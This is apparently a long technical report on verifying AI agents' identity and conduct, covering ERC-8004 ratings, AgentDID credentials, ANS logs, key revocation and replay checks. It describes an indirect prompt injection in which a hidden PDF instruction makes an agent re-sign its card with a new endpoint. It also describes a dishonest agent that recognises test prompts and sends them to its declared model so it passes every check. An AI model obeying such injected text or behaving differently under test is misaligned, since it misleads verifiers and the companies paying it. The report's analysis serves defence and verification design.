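An earlier text on Ethereum's standards site had stricter rules. It limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required a client to have the agent's signed permission to submit one. This kept out strangers, but an agent could withhold permission from customers who were likely to complain, and its owner could still give permission to other accounts they controlled. The January 2026 specification included in *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation* uses the present open-ended number for scores.

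The new number format makes the average easy to distort. If an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single further rating of

*v* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

moves the mean to any target *t*. Say that Northfield has 20 ratings with a mean of 95. A competitor who wants to bring the mean down to zero submits 21 × 0 − 20 × 95 = −1,900, and the contract accepts it, because its only limit on size is 10^38 in either direction.

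The caller is meant to defend against this by choosing whose ratings to count. The contract's summary function won't run without a list of reviewers, and if the competitor isn't on the list, the −1,900 has no effect. The average is therefore useful only if the payment agent knows which reviewers to trust. Ethereum's specification was written in the expectation that separate services would rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues report that none exist yet.

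### Validation of an agent's work

ERC-8004 also defines a contract for independent checks of individual jobs. Northfield would submit a validator's address, a link to the job's inputs and outputs, and a hash of that data. The validator examines the job and returns a score from 0 (failed) to 100 (passed), with an optional link to its evidence. Only the named validator can respond, and it can respond more than once, for example with a provisional score and then a final one.

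The standard mentions three main methods of validation. In *staked re-execution*, parties who have put up money rerun the job and can lose it if they cheat. The second method is a zero-knowledge proof that a given model produced a given output, and the third is a report from a trusted execution environment. The standard leaves the penalties and the details of each method to the validators.

In the forum thread on *ERC-8004*, the developers of AgentChain describe a version of staked re-execution they have built on a test network. The client deposits the payment, and the worker deposits collateral and returns a result. Anyone then has 24 hours to dispute it. In a dispute, the two sides repeatedly divide the computation and identify the part they disagree on, until one step is left. Each round cuts the disputed part to an eighth, so 11 rounds are enough for four billion steps. The contract checks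 the remaining step and takes the loser's deposit.

A score of 100 from AgentChain would mean that the worker ran the agreed computation correctly. If Northfield's payment-matching program has a bug, a correct run reproduces the bug and still scores 100. Since the dispute period lasts at least a day, the score would also come too late for an invoice that the payment agent has to pay this afternoon, and could only add to Northfield's record.

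A more basic weakness is that the agent's owner picks the validator. Northfield could choose a lenient one, or another account of its own, and could submit only the jobs that went well. The payment agent can tell the contract to count only validators it trusts, but this again requires a list. *ERC-8294*, a proposed extension, would let a network of independent validators replace a single validator, which could be bribed or hacked, or could collude with the agent.

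So far this part of ERC-8004 exists mainly as a specification. Xiong and colleagues found no validation contract on the main networks of the three blockchains they studied up to 13 May 2026, and Chain.Love warns that the specification is still changing in discussions with developers of trusted execution environments.

### Credentials for a decentralized identifier

ERC-8004 keeps ratings on the blockchain, but other designs store only the agent's keys there and have the agent carry signed statements about what it can do. These designs use two standards from W3C, the web's main standards body. A *decentralized identifier* (DID) is an identifier whose owner controls its keys and doesn't need a central authority to issue it. Looking up a DID returns a document with the owner's public keys and, usually, a contact address. A *verifiable credential* is a set of claims about the holder of an identifier,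 signed by an issuer.

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies both standards to AI agents. Northfield would create two key pairs for its agent, one *operational* and one *administrative*, and register the public keys on a blockchain. The agent would use the operational key for everyday signing. A thief who copied that key from the agent's server could impersonate the agent but couldn't lock Northfield out, because only the administrative key can change the DID's document.

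The agent then asks issuers for credentials. Xu and colleagues expect an issuer to check each claim before signing:

- For the agent's origin, the issuer gets a signed statement from the company that controls it.
- For its language model, the issuer sends a new prompt and looks in the answer for a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the model.
- For its tools, the issuer sends test requests to each one.
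- For its skills, the issuer runs a standard benchmark.

Their sample credential reports a result on AgentBench, a set of tests for agents. Reduced to its main fields, it reads:

```json
{
  "type": ["VerifiableCredential", "AgentCapabilityCredential"],
  "credentialSubject": {
    "id": "did:agent:123456789abcdefghi",
    "evaluation": {
      "ratingSystem": "AgentBench v0.2 (Comprehensive)",
      "ratingValue": "0.785",
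      "bestRating": "1.000"
    }
  }
}
```

The full sample also has a link to the test report, a hash of the test data and four component scores: 0.82 for planning, 0.75 for using tools in a web shop, 0.68 for operating a computer and 0.89 for lateral thinking. The overall score of 0.785 is their unweighted average, so a caller who needs an agent to operate a computer is better served by the 0.68. The numbers are examples of the format and don't come from an experiment.

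In the terms used earlier, this is a tested capability. But the sample credential doesn't name the model that was tested, so if Northfield replaces the model, its agent can keep presenting the 0.785 score until the credential expires or the issuer withdraws it.

### How the agent proves that a credential is its own

Anyone who has seen a credential can copy it, so the payment agent has to check that Northfield's agent is the one that the credential describes:

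1. The payment agent sends a *nonce*, a random number that it uses only once.
2. Northfield's agent puts the nonce and its credentials into one message and signs it with the operational key.
3. The payment agent looks up the DID on the blockchain, gets the public key, and checks the signature and the nonce.
4. It checks that each credential has a valid signature from an issuer on its own list of trusted issuers, concerns this DID, and has not expired.

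A thief with a copy of the credential fails at step 3, because they can't sign the new nonce.

Xu and colleagues add two checks of the agent's current state. In a *readiness probe*, the payment agent sets a small task with a time limit, such as summarising a text, reporting the date and computing the text's hash. In a *context check*, both agents hash their record of the conversation and compare the results. The probe shows that the agent is online and can use the tools the task needs at that moment. It doesn't show who did the work, since a dishonest agent could forward the task to another agent and sign the answer. A matching hash shows only that the agent can produce the same transcript, and its language model may still have lost track of the conversation.

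Xu and colleagues tested the speed and cost of the system on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum. Registering an agent took 15.37 seconds on average over 100 registrations. Each registration would have cost about $0.88 on the main Ethereum network, at average prices for the year to November 2025. Checking an agent's identity took about 6.5 seconds, most of it spent waiting for the blockchain. The readiness probe took about as long, because of the language model, and the whole procedure took about 13.5 seconds. The total time stayed the same when they increased the number of agent pairs running at once from one to 50. The 50 pairs together completed 3.25 checks per second.

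These results show that the system works at a small scale, but fifty pairs are far fewer than the "millions of AI agents" that Xu and colleagues designed it for. The experiments also did not measure how well issuers would detect false claims. The prototype's issuer fills in a stored template with the agent's identifier and signs it, and the security analysis assumes that issuers do their job correctly.

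### Putting a certificate log's root on a ledger

A certificate system can also use a blockchain for just one purpose, to date its records. Courtney and colleagues propose this for ANS, whose transparency log combines all registrations into a single root hash. The format comes from Snitker, in *HCS-27 Standard*, a draft for publishing such hashes on Hedera, a public ledger that puts messages in order and gives each a time. Without its signature and a few descriptive fields, Snitker's example message is

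```json
{ "p": "hcs-27",
  "op": "register",
  "metadata": {
    "root": { "treeSize": "123456", "rootHashB64u": "fTVIY3QJB..." },
    "prev": { "treeSize": "120000", "rootHashB64u": "n19T4X4w..." } } }
```

The log has grown from 120,000 entries at the previous message to 123,456 now, so this one message covers 3,456 new entries in at most a kilobyte. The entries stay off the ledger. An operator might publish a message every five minutes.

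Suppose the paying company sends $50,000 on 10 June to an account that Northfield's version 1.4.0 gave it. Northfield later claims that it had replaced that version with 1.5.0 on 9 June. A cooperative log operator could rebuild the log with a false entry for 9 June and sign a new root. Anyone could detect the change by checking the rebuilt log against the root that the operator published on the ledger on 9 June. Without the ledger, the paying company could expose the change only if someone had kept an old root. Courtney and colleagues point out that even someone who steals the log's signing key can't insert a root into the ledger's past.

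The protection covers only the past. If the operator and the registration authority agree to enter a false registration today, the ledger will still date it accurately. An entry also has no independent date until the next message, which comes up to five minutes later in Snitker's example.

The `prev` field only repeats the last published root, so an operator who has rewritten the log can still copy the correct value into it. To detect the rewrite, an auditor needs a proof that the new log contains everything in the old one, and the operator has to supply that proof from outside the ledger. Snitker warns that operators could withhold proofs, publish late, or run two conflicting series of messages for different audiences. He advises auditors to pick one series and watch it.

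### The case for a blockchain

The usual argument for a blockchain is that agents from different companies share no registrar. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, argue that central registration suits long-lasting accounts, whereas operators copy and retire agents at machine speed on platforms that don't trust one another. An owner can generate an identifier from a key without anyone's permission. Xiong and colleagues add that web certificates authenticate domains but contain no information about conduct, and that everyone must trust the operator of a central rating site. On a permissionless blockchain, no company can refuse to list an agent or quietly remove its bad ratings.

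In practice there is more central control than this suggests. Chain.Love's registry contracts are upgradeable and have a named owner account, so whoever controls that account can presumably replace the rules. ERC-8004 has a separate registry on each blockchain, and an agent's claim to be the same agent on two of them is unverified. According to *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, agents operate on more than 23 blockchains. The proposal would give each agent a single identity and rating across all of them.

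Another advantage is that smart contracts can read the records directly. One contributor to the ERC-8004 forum thread suggested that a contract could hold a client's payment and release it once a validator approves the work. The paying company could deposit its $50,000 in such a contract, and neither side would need a bank or a court to enforce the deal. A certificate log can't easily support this, because contracts can't fetch its entries. This seems to be the strongest reason to choose a blockchain, though it applies only to payments made on the blockchain. It also makes the validator more important, because the contract will release the money even if the validator approves bad work by mistake.

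### Off-chain facts, cost and privacy

Nearly everything that the payment agent wants to know is a fact about the world outside the blockchain: whether agent 4127 belongs to Northfield, which model the agent runs, whether it matches payments correctly. Ethereum's text on ERC-8004 concedes that the standard "cannot cryptographically guarantee that advertised capabilities are functional and non-malicious" and leaves that to ratings, validators and trusted hardware. Each design therefore has to bring back someone to vouch for the facts:

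| Design | What the blockchain or ledger holds | Who vouches for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | Number, owner, pointer, ratings | Reviewers and validators |
| AgentDID | The agent's public keys | Credential issuers |
| ANS with HCS-27 | The log's root hashes | The registration authority and any outside auditors |

Ramil and colleagues, who favour decentralized identifiers, object to designs that depend on outside issuers, because someone who takes over a trusted issuer can have it certify a substituted model and every signature will still be valid. They would also compare the agent's behaviour with a recorded profile, which could reveal a substitution without the issuer's help. Xiong and colleagues make a similar criticism of ERC-8004, which leaves the meaning of ratings, the evidence behind them and the defence against fake reviewers to outside systems that do not yet exist.

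The cost and delay of registration matter most for short-lived agents. If Northfield registered a new identity for every helper it starts, each registration would cost $0.88 and take 15 seconds, while some helpers run for only a few seconds. Developers in the ERC-8004 thread also complain that transaction fees make payments under a dollar impractical, and some have turned to services that remove the fee for the user. Publishing one root hash for thousands of registrations is much cheaper, but contracts then cannot read the facts about each agent from the ledger.

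A public record can also reveal more than a company wants. Each rating in ERC-8004 permanently shows the client's account next to the agent's number, so a competitor who works out which accounts belong to which companies can list Northfield's customers. HCS-27 keeps individual registrations off the ledger, but Snitker notes that the growing entry count still reveals how busy a registry is. For AgentDID, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that repeated checks of an agent's state could expose how it operates, and leave a solution to future work.

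## Holding keys and withdrawing attestations

If a thief copies the key that signs Northfield's manifest, the payment agent will accept the thief's manifests until someone withdraws the key and the payment agent finds out.

### Who holds which key

Operators normally generate their own keys. Courtney and colleagues specify that in ANS, the registration authority never creates, handles or sees an agent's private key. The developer kit that automates registration can create the key in a hardware module or the operating system's key store, if the machine has one. The kit is therefore also a target, because a tampered version could copy the keys as it creates them.

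Several other keys matter to the same agent, and a thief can do something different with each:

| Key | Who holds it | What a thief can do |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's key, which signs the manifest | Northfield | Sign a card with another `url` or invented skills |
| Agent's key, which answers callers | The server that runs the agent | Pose as the agent in live exchanges, but not change its signed card |
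| Registrar's key | The ANS registration authority | Submit false registrations to the log |
| Private authority's key | The authority behind ANS identity certificates | Issue an identity certificate for any agent in the system |
| Log key | The log's operator | Sign a false version of the log |
| Owner's key on a blockchain | Northfield | Change the agent's pointer, redirect its payments or give the token away |

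ANS limits some of this damage. Every log entry records which machine processed the registration, so auditors can trace what a thief did with one registrar's key. The registrar also has no permission to write the DNS records that hold certificate hashes, so a thief with only that key can't make a false registration pass the Silver check. Theft of the log key is more serious. Courtney and colleagues warn that it would make every record in the log untrustworthy, so they keep the key on a different machine from the log.

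The CA/Browser Forum, a body of certification authorities and browser makers, sets strict rules for the web's most valuable keys. Its *Latest Baseline Requirements* require authorities to keep their keys in certified hardware, and require an authorised person to give a direct command each time a root authority signs a certificate. Software publishers have also had to keep their signing keys in certified hardware since June 2023, according to the security vendor AppViewX. A key that signs agent cards serves much the same purpose, but an operator can keep it in an ordinary file.

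### Why the agent should not sign its own manifest

Certified hardware stops a thief from copying a key, but the machine that uses the key can still sign the wrong thing. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, point out that agents read documents, e-mails, databases and web pages, and that an attacker can hide instructions in any of them, which is called *indirect prompt injection*.

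A customer could send Northfield's agent a PDF with a hidden instruction to put a new endpoint in its card and sign the card again. If the agent has a signing tool, the hardware module will sign the new card because the request comes from an authorized machine. The key never leaves the chip, but the payment agent still receives an altered card with a valid signature.

Northfield can easily avoid this because a card changes only when Northfield releases a new version. It can keep the publisher's key in its release system, sign each card there after someone approves the change, and give the running agent only the signed card.

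The agent still needs its own key to answer live challenges. In AgentDID, the scheme of Xu and colleagues, this is the operational key. A tricked agent could sign a false message with that key, but it couldn't redirect its callers, because changing the endpoint requires the administrative key. Northfield can get a similar separation in ERC-8004 by leaving the agent without access to the token's owner account and giving it a separate wallet with little money in it.

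Trujillo's draft requires two signatures on every policy change, one from the agent's owner and one from a *policy authority* that signs only after automated checks. A verifier must refuse the policy if the same key made both signatures, so a thief with only one key can't change the policy. However, a small company might keep both keys on the same machine, and no verifier could detect this.

### Changing keys

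*Rotation* means replacing a key on a schedule, whether or not anyone has stolen it. This limits how long an unnoticed thief can use a copy, but only if the operator generates a new key. If Northfield renews a certificate for its old key, the thief can use the new certificate too, because certificates are public.

ANS requires a new identity certificate for every version of an agent. The old version's certificate stays valid until it expires or the operator revokes it. The sample registration in the draft lasts seven months. At that duration, an operator that released a new version every week and retired none would have about 30 valid identity certificates at once. If each certificate had its own key, a thief could target any of 30 keys.

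Trujillo takes the opposite approach and requires the registry to revoke an agent's old certificate when it issues a new one. A verifier that finds two unrevoked certificates for one agent must refuse both. This leaves fewer keys to steal, but a caller whose revocation data is an hour old could see two certificates that appear valid and turn away an honest agent.

An overlap avoids that problem. ANS registrars announce a new key with a future start date and use both keys during the changeover. Northfield could do something similar with its A2A key set:

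1. Add the new key to the file beside the old one.
2. Sign the card with both keys.
3. Wait until callers have downloaded the new file.
4. Delete the old key.

After a theft, though, the owner has to revoke the stolen key immediately, which also invalidates the signatures made with it. Trujillo argues that this is necessary because a verifier can't tell whether a signature was made before or after the theft. If Northfield signed 40 agents' cards with one key, it would have to sign all 40 again. An independently dated log entry could in principle keep the older signatures valid, but Courtney and colleagues also treat a key's old signatures as invalid once the key is revoked.

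Frequent tool changes add to all of this work. If a company has 200 agents that share a tool, and the tool changes every day, ANS would require 200 registrations a day. The draft's target for a registrar is 1,000 an hour, or 24,000 a day, so 120 such companies would use all of that capacity. Under Zhou's certificates, which cover an agent's tools, all 200 agents would stop each day until someone reauthorised them.

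Approving the changes is probably a bigger problem than the computing. Nobody will read 200 changes a day carefully, so the company will let a program approve them, and the signing key will be on a machine that is always connected. One compromise is to sign automatically when only a tool's version has changed, and to ask a person to approve any change to a permission or an endpoint.

### Revocation lists and online checks

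To withdraw a certificate, an authority adds its serial number to a signed *revocation list* that verifiers can download. Under the CA/Browser Forum's rules, the authority must revoke a certificate within 24 hours of getting evidence that the certificate's key is compromised. For most other faults, such as inaccurate information, it has up to five days. The certificate's holder can request revocation, and anyone else can report a problem, which the authority must investigate. If the paying company noticed the theft before Northfield did, the company could report it.

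Authorities have repeatedly missed these deadlines. CA/Browser Forum's *Revocation Timelines* (2024) describes numerous recent revocations that took longer than five days. In Mozilla's *DigiCert*, the public record of one delay, Google's Chrome team reports that several major customers had trouble replacing their certificates within 24 hours. Revoking a certificate before the customer has replaced it can take the customer's service offline, so customers have good reason to ask for more time. A company whose agents collect its payments would presumably do the same.

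The lists are also large. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) counts about 3,000 of them, totaling 300 megabytes. Firefox now downloads a compressed version that covers all of the roughly four million revoked certificates in about 300 kilobytes a day, and updates it every 12 hours. Chrome's daily list includes only about 1% of revocations. Agents usually use neither list, because the standard connection libraries of languages such as Python and Go don't check revocation unless the developer adds it. Even if Northfield's certificate were revoked within the hour, the payment agent might never check whether it was still valid.

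The older alternative is to ask the authority about each certificate when it is used, through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The web is abandoning this method. Let's Encrypt, a large free authority, shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025, mainly because each request reveals to the authority which website a particular visitor is opening (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). The service was also handling about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. If agents used the same check, the authority could see which supplier a company was about to deal with.

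An online check also needs a rule for when no answer arrives. Browsers have generally continued without an answer, so an attacker who can block it defeats the check. Trujillo requires verifiers to refuse instead, and says this is the rule that "implementations most often relax under operational pressure". But if verifiers refuse, anyone who can knock the status service offline can stop every agent that depends on it.

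*Stapling* removes the privacy problem. The server fetches a recent signed answer about its own certificate and sends both to the caller, who then doesn't have to contact the authority. Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* reports that a certificate flag to make stapling compulsory never gained wide browser support. Agent protocols could require stapling from the start because they have fewer old programs to accommodate.

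### Certificates that expire quickly

Web authorities increasingly let certificates expire instead of revoking them. The maximum lifetime of a web certificate fell from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. No authority or browser maker voted against the schedule, though five authorities abstained. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that revocation works only if several parties each act in time, whereas verifiers enforce expiry dates very reliably.

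Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* gives 90 days as the authority's default certificate lifetime, with a maximum of 45 days planned by February 2028. Customers can also choose certificates that last 160 hours, or just over six days. McPherrin (2026) recommends these in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* as a way to depend less on revocation. Industry rules don't require authorities to revoke such short-lived certificates.

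Certificates for signing software are the closest match to a key that signs manifests, and they last much longer. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) reduced their maximum lifetime from 39 months to 460 days, starting on 1 March 2026. Without working revocation, someone who stole the signing key could still use it for more than a year.

A short certificate lifetime protects Northfield only if the thief can't order the next certificate. If one server holds both the agent's key and the credentials for the account Northfield uses to order certificates, a thief who breaks into that server gets both. Honest agents also depend on renewal, and in ANS the registrar can't renew a certificate for an operator whose systems are down, because it doesn't have the operator's key.

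Agents that call other agents may also need certificates for their side of the connection. Let's Encrypt scheduled its certificates for this purpose to end on 8 July 2026, so operators who relied on them need another issuer. ANS is unaffected because its callers use identity certificates from a private authority.

### Status lists and key sets

An auditor may want to withdraw a test result without affecting Northfield's identity. W3C's Bitstring Status List standard does this for verifiable credentials. The issuer publishes a long string of zeros and ones and gives each credential a position in it. To withdraw a credential, the issuer changes its zero to a one. A verifier downloads the whole string, which has at least 131,072 positions, so the issuer can't tell which credential the verifier is checking. How quickly a withdrawal reaches verifiers depends on how long they keep their copy of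 the string.

AgentDID's verification steps don't include such a check. If the issuer discovered in April that Northfield's benchmark score was wrong, a payment agent that followed those steps would accept the score until it expired.

For an A2A card, Northfield can delete the key from its key set. Callers that download the key set afterwards won't find the key and will reject the card. But callers that already saved the key, including those that got it directly from Northfield, won't notice the deletion, so Northfield has to notify them another way. Deleting a key also invalidates every card that Northfield signed with it. Callers can't tell whether the key was stolen or the key set contains a mistake, so they may treat the failure as a fault and try again.

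### Log entries and monitors

When an operator asks ANS to revoke a registration, the registrar adds a revocation entry to the transparency log. The draft sets a target of under five minutes for the revocation to appear in the private authority's lists and status service. This target covers identity certificates, but the payment agent receives Northfield's server certificate, which is revoked under the web's slower rules.

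Revoking one version may not affect the server certificate. If Northfield revokes 1.4.0 while 1.5.0 is active, the certificate and its hash in DNS stay in place because the two versions share them. The payment agent's Bronze and Silver checks still pass, so the agent has to look up version 1.4.0 in the log to learn of the revocation.

A signed receipt attached to the card proves that a registration entered the log, but it remains valid after a later entry revokes that registration. A payment agent about to send $50,000 should therefore also check the registration's current status in the log. DNS can add a further delay. In the draft's example, other servers may keep copies of the agent's DNS records for an hour, so callers could still find the agent for up to an hour after its operator deletes the records.

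Outside monitors aim to detect a change in an agent's DNS records within 24 hours. They publish signed findings with evidence but can't revoke anything, and the registrar must not act on one monitor's report alone. Once enough monitors agree, the registrar checks the evidence itself and can publish a *suppression*. Directories that follow the log then stop listing the agent. Unlike a revocation, a suppression can be reversed.

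These rules stop a dishonest monitor from removing a competitor's agent, but following them takes time, and the draft sets no target for the steps after detection. A caller that already has the agent's address can still use the agent during a suppression. The monitors also can't detect a thief who has copied a key without changing any DNS record or card.

### Status changes on a blockchain

In AgentDID, Northfield withdraws a stolen operational key by using the administrative key to replace it in the agent's public record. Anyone who looks up the agent afterwards gets the new key. In ERC-8004, the owner can redirect the pointer to a new registration file, perhaps one that marks the agent as retired. Both changes can be made at any time without an authority's approval.

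Xu and colleagues found that registering an agent on a test network took about 15 seconds, and an update should take about as long. On Ethereum, a block usually becomes final about 15 minutes later. A cautious payment agent could stop trusting a key as soon as its removal appears on the chain, but wait for finality before accepting the replacement.

### A key stolen at noon

Suppose a thief copies the key of Northfield's agent at noon on Monday. If Northfield relies on revocation, the thief can use the key for

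exposure = time to detect the theft + time to request revocation + time to publish it + time that verifiers keep old answers

If Northfield instead uses 24-hour certificates and no revocation, the exposure lasts until the current certificate expires. At worst, Northfield renewed it just before noon, and the thief has until noon on Tuesday.

The table assumes that Northfield requests revocation as soon as it notices the theft, that callers keep a status answer for up to an hour, and that callers who use a blockchain wait 15 minutes for finality and keep no older copy. It also assumes that each 24-hour certificate has a new key.

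| Longest exposure | Theft noticed after 1 hour | After 1 day | After 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour certificate, no revocation | 24 h | 24 h | 24 h |
| 5-minute status service, answers kept for 1 hour | 2 h 5 min | 25 h 5 min | 73 h 5 min |
| Change on a blockchain | 1 h 15 min | 24 h 15 min | 72 h 15 min |

Once Northfield knows of the theft, the status service ends the exposure in at most 65 minutes and the blockchain in at most 15, while with the 24-hour certificate Northfield can only wait for it to expire. But the certificate is the only one of the three that limits the damage from an unnoticed theft. The status service gives a shorter exposure than the certificate only if Northfield notices the theft within 22 hours and 55 minutes. Combining a 24-hour certificate with the status service gives the shorter of their two exposures in each column.

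How quickly Northfield detects a stolen key usually matters more than whether it uses a certificate or a blockchain. Detection depends on which key the thief has. Blockchain transactions made with Northfield's owner key are public, as are false registrations in the ANS log, so Northfield can set alerts for both. But if the thief uses the agent's key only in private exchanges with customers, no log or blockchain records it, and Northfield may first hear of it from a customer who has paid the wrong account.

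Revocation doesn't bring that money back. If the thief sends false bank details at 12:30 and the payment agent pays at 12:31, none of these mechanisms is fast enough. The paying company could hold its first payment to any new account for a day and then ask Northfield's agent to confirm the details. If certificates last 24 hours, the thief would no longer have a valid one by then and couldn't confirm the details, even if nobody had noticed the theft.

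### Lost keys, sold agents and permanent records

If Northfield loses the key to its web certificate, it can prove again that it controls its domain and get a new certificate. ERC-8004 has no issuer that could restore Northfield's control in this way. If Northfield loses the owner key for agent 4127 and has authorised no other account, it can no longer change the pointer, update the payment address or transfer the token. With an `https` pointer, it can still edit the file on its web server. With the other common kinds of pointer, it can't change the file, and the payment agent may still find an endpoint years after Northfield stopped using it.

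Northfield can prepare for this by authorising a second account, which could move the token to a new owner account. It could also hold the token in a contract that requires two of three keys. But a backup account adds another key that could be stolen, and a thief with the owner key can transfer the token to themselves, after which the registry treats them as the owner. Northfield's best remedy may be to act outside the blockchain and remove the file it hosts on its domain to vouch for agent 4127, though only callers that check the file will notice.

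An owner can also sell the token, and the ratings go with it. Someone could buy an agent with 300 good ratings and replace everything behind it. The blockchain records each transfer, so the payment agent could look up the latest one and ignore any ratings from before it. That doesn't work if the seller hands over the account's private key instead, because the token then stays in the same account.

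Domains can also change owners, so under ANS the registrar checks control of the domain again at each renewal and new version, and monitors watch the domain's ownership record. If the registrar detects a new holder, it must revoke the old registration. The buyer still gets a name that other agents may remember, but must register as a new provider.

Withdrawn records remain visible in both systems, as flagged ratings in ERC-8004 and as earlier entries in the ANS log. This helps auditors, as Xiong and colleagues note of the ratings, because nobody can hide a past bad rating or revoked version. But a program that ignores the flag will count a withdrawn rating, and a company can't remove a false accusation. Personal details are a particular risk. Trujillo advises against putting an e-mail address in a certificate's owner field, because every party the agent contacts will see it. On a blockchain,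 the address would also be permanent.

### When an issuer loses its key

Short lifetimes and quick status changes protect against the theft of one agent's key, but a thief with an issuer's key can make new certificates, with any dates, for agents that never asked for them. Trujillo's draft requires replacing every certificate in the system after such a theft. On the web, when an intermediate authority is compromised, the authority above it has seven days to revoke the intermediate's certificate. In AgentDID, each verifier has to learn of the theft and remove the issuer from its own list of trusted issuers.

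In the comparison below, the 24-hour certificate has no revocation service.

| | A2A key set | ANS v2 | 24-hour certificate | AgentDID | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can revoke? | Whoever controls the key file | The operator or registrar, but not monitors | Nobody; it expires | The holder of the administrative key | The token's owner and accounts it has authorised |
| How fast? | When callers next download the file | Target under 5 minutes for identity certificates, plus caching; up to a day or more for server certificates | Up to 24 hours | Seconds to about 15 minutes for keys; credentials last until they expire | Seconds to about 15 minutes |
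| Must the verifier be online? | Yes, to notice a deleted key | Yes, to see a revocation | No, but it needs a correct clock | Yes | Yes |
| What does a lost key cost? | A new key and new signatures on every card | A new key and certificate | A new key and certificate | Little for the operational key; control of the identity for the administrative key | Control of the agent's number, unless another account can manage it |
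| What does a compromised issuer cost? | There is no outside issuer, but an intruder on the web server can add a false key | False registrations that auditors can trace, or replacement of all identity certificates | False certificates until verifiers drop the issuer | False credentials until each verifier drops the issuer | There is no identity issuer, but a compromised validator can approve bad work |
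| What is public? | Cards and public keys | Every registration, version and revocation | The domain name, if a public authority issued it | The identifier, keys, endpoint and all changes | Owner accounts, transfers, ratings and clients' accounts |

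## What can be proved from a valid attestation

Suppose Northfield's auditor has signed the March test result, and the payment agent finds the signature valid. The paying company still needs six premises before it can conclude that Northfield's agent will handle today's $50,000 invoice well:

| Premise | What cryptography contributes | What it leaves to evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has stolen the auditor's key | Hardware that prevents copying, and revocation after a known theft | Whether a theft has gone unnoticed |
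| The key belongs to the auditor named | A certificate chain or registry entry | Whether the authority checked the name properly |
| The auditor examined the agent | A date and a hash of the report | Whether the tests took place |
| The result was true in March | Nothing | The size and quality of the test |
| The same system is running now | Tool hashes, hardware reports and replay checks, each for part of the system | Everything those checks leave out |
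| Today's work resembles the test | Nothing | How the March payments compare with this invoice |

Small doubts add up along this chain. If the paying company is 95% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, it can be only about 74% sure (0.95^6) that all six hold. A stronger signature algorithm would hardly change that figure, because most of the doubt comes from other sources.

Cryptography gives the strongest support to the two premises about the key. Zhou writes that "signing proves attribution, not computational fidelity", because an agent with a valid certificate can run any model and sign the output. Zhou's formal results concern the premise that the same system is still running.

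### How much a run of passed checks shows

Zhou uses replay verification to detect a substituted model. His *bounded divergence* theorem gives the strength of the evidence when every rerun matches the recorded output.

Say that Northfield has secretly replaced its declared model, and that the substitute gives a different answer on a share *p* of prompts. One randomly chosen prompt exposes the substitute with probability *p* and misses it with probability 1 − *p*. The substitute therefore passes *n* independent checks with probability

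(1 − *p*)^*n*

The verifier picks a small probability *α* of being fooled, such as 1%, and asks which value of *p* would give exactly that probability. Calling that value *ε*,

(1 − *ε*)^*n* = *α*, so *ε* = 1 − *α*^(1/*n*)

A substitute that differs on more than *ε* of prompts would pass all *n* checks less than *α* of the time. After *n* passes, the verifier can say with confidence 1 − *α* that the substitute differs on at most *ε* of prompts. At 99% confidence the formula gives:

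| Checks passed | Largest share of prompts that may differ |
|---|---|
| 10 | 36.9% |
| 25 | 16.8% |
| 50 | 8.8% |
| 100 | 4.5% |
| 200 | 2.3% |
| 500 | 0.9% |
| 46,050 | 0.01% |

(Zhou gives 8.9% for 50 checks, which is a slight rounding error.) The confidence level applies to a single round of checks. If Northfield can try a new substitute after each failure, a bad one will eventually pass.

The bound is weak against rare faults. A substitute that misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000 passes 50 checks with probability 0.9999^50, or about 0.995. The verifier needs about 46,000 checks to bound the fault rate at one in 10,000. If Northfield's agent handles 10,000 requests a month, such a fault occurs about once a month, and the request it affects could be the $50,000 invoice. Every prompt counts equally in the theorem, however much money is at stake, so a sensible verifier would replay every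 large invoice and sample only the small ones.

Replay is much better at detecting an operator who swaps in a cheaper model for all of its work. Zhou estimates that an unrelated model passes a single check about 2% of the time, so its chance of passing ten is around 10^-17.

The theorem also depends on what counts as a different answer. Zhou's main measure is the share of character positions at which two outputs agree. The pass threshold is 98% for code but only 10% for prose, because an honest model often rephrases its own prose. If the substitute changes only the eight-digit account number in a 400-character message with bank details, at least 392 characters still match. That is 98%, so the message passes even the threshold for code. Zhou combines this measure with three others based on shared words and phrases, but one altered number would barely change those either. An exact comparison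 would catch the change, but an honest model would also fail it unless it repeated its output exactly.

### Announced tests and finished work

The formula assumes that the agent treats a checked prompt like any other, but some models recognise tests. If the auditor publishes the test prompts, or writes them in a recognisable style, a dishonest agent can send those prompts to the declared model and everything else to the substitute. It then passes every check, however large *p* is, so the bound no longer applies.

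The verifier can avoid this by choosing what to check after the agent has answered. Zhou's design keeps a ledger of interactions that makes this possible:

1. The payment agent sends a request, and both agents sign a record that contains its hash.
2. Northfield's agent answers, and the hash of the answer goes into the ledger.
3. Later, the verifier picks records at random and asks for the original texts.
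4. The verifier checks the texts against the hashes, reruns the declared model and compares.

Northfield's agent can't change its answer after learning that the verifier has picked that answer. It also can't substitute a more convenient request, because the payment agent signed the hash of the real one. The sample comes from the agent's actual work, so the verifier doesn't have to guess what typical prompts look like.

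This kind of check is better at discouraging repeated cheating than at preventing a single theft. A verifier that replays 1% of records has a 1% chance of catching one false invoice and a 63% chance of catching at least one of a hundred false invoices. Either way, the paying company has already sent the money. The verifier also needs access to the same version of the model, and models vary widely in how closely they repeat their own answers.

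### One unverifiable agent in a chain

Northfield's invoice may depend on several agents. Suppose a salesperson approves an order, an order agent records it, a pricing agent works out the price, and the invoicing agent writes the bill:

salesperson → order agent → pricing agent → invoicing agent

The pricing agent's model gives such variable answers that nobody can replay it. The agent returns a price of $50,000 when the right price is $5,000, and the invoicing agent writes a $50,000 invoice. When the verifier replays the invoicing agent, the replay succeeds because that agent correctly used the price it received, even though the invoice is wrong.

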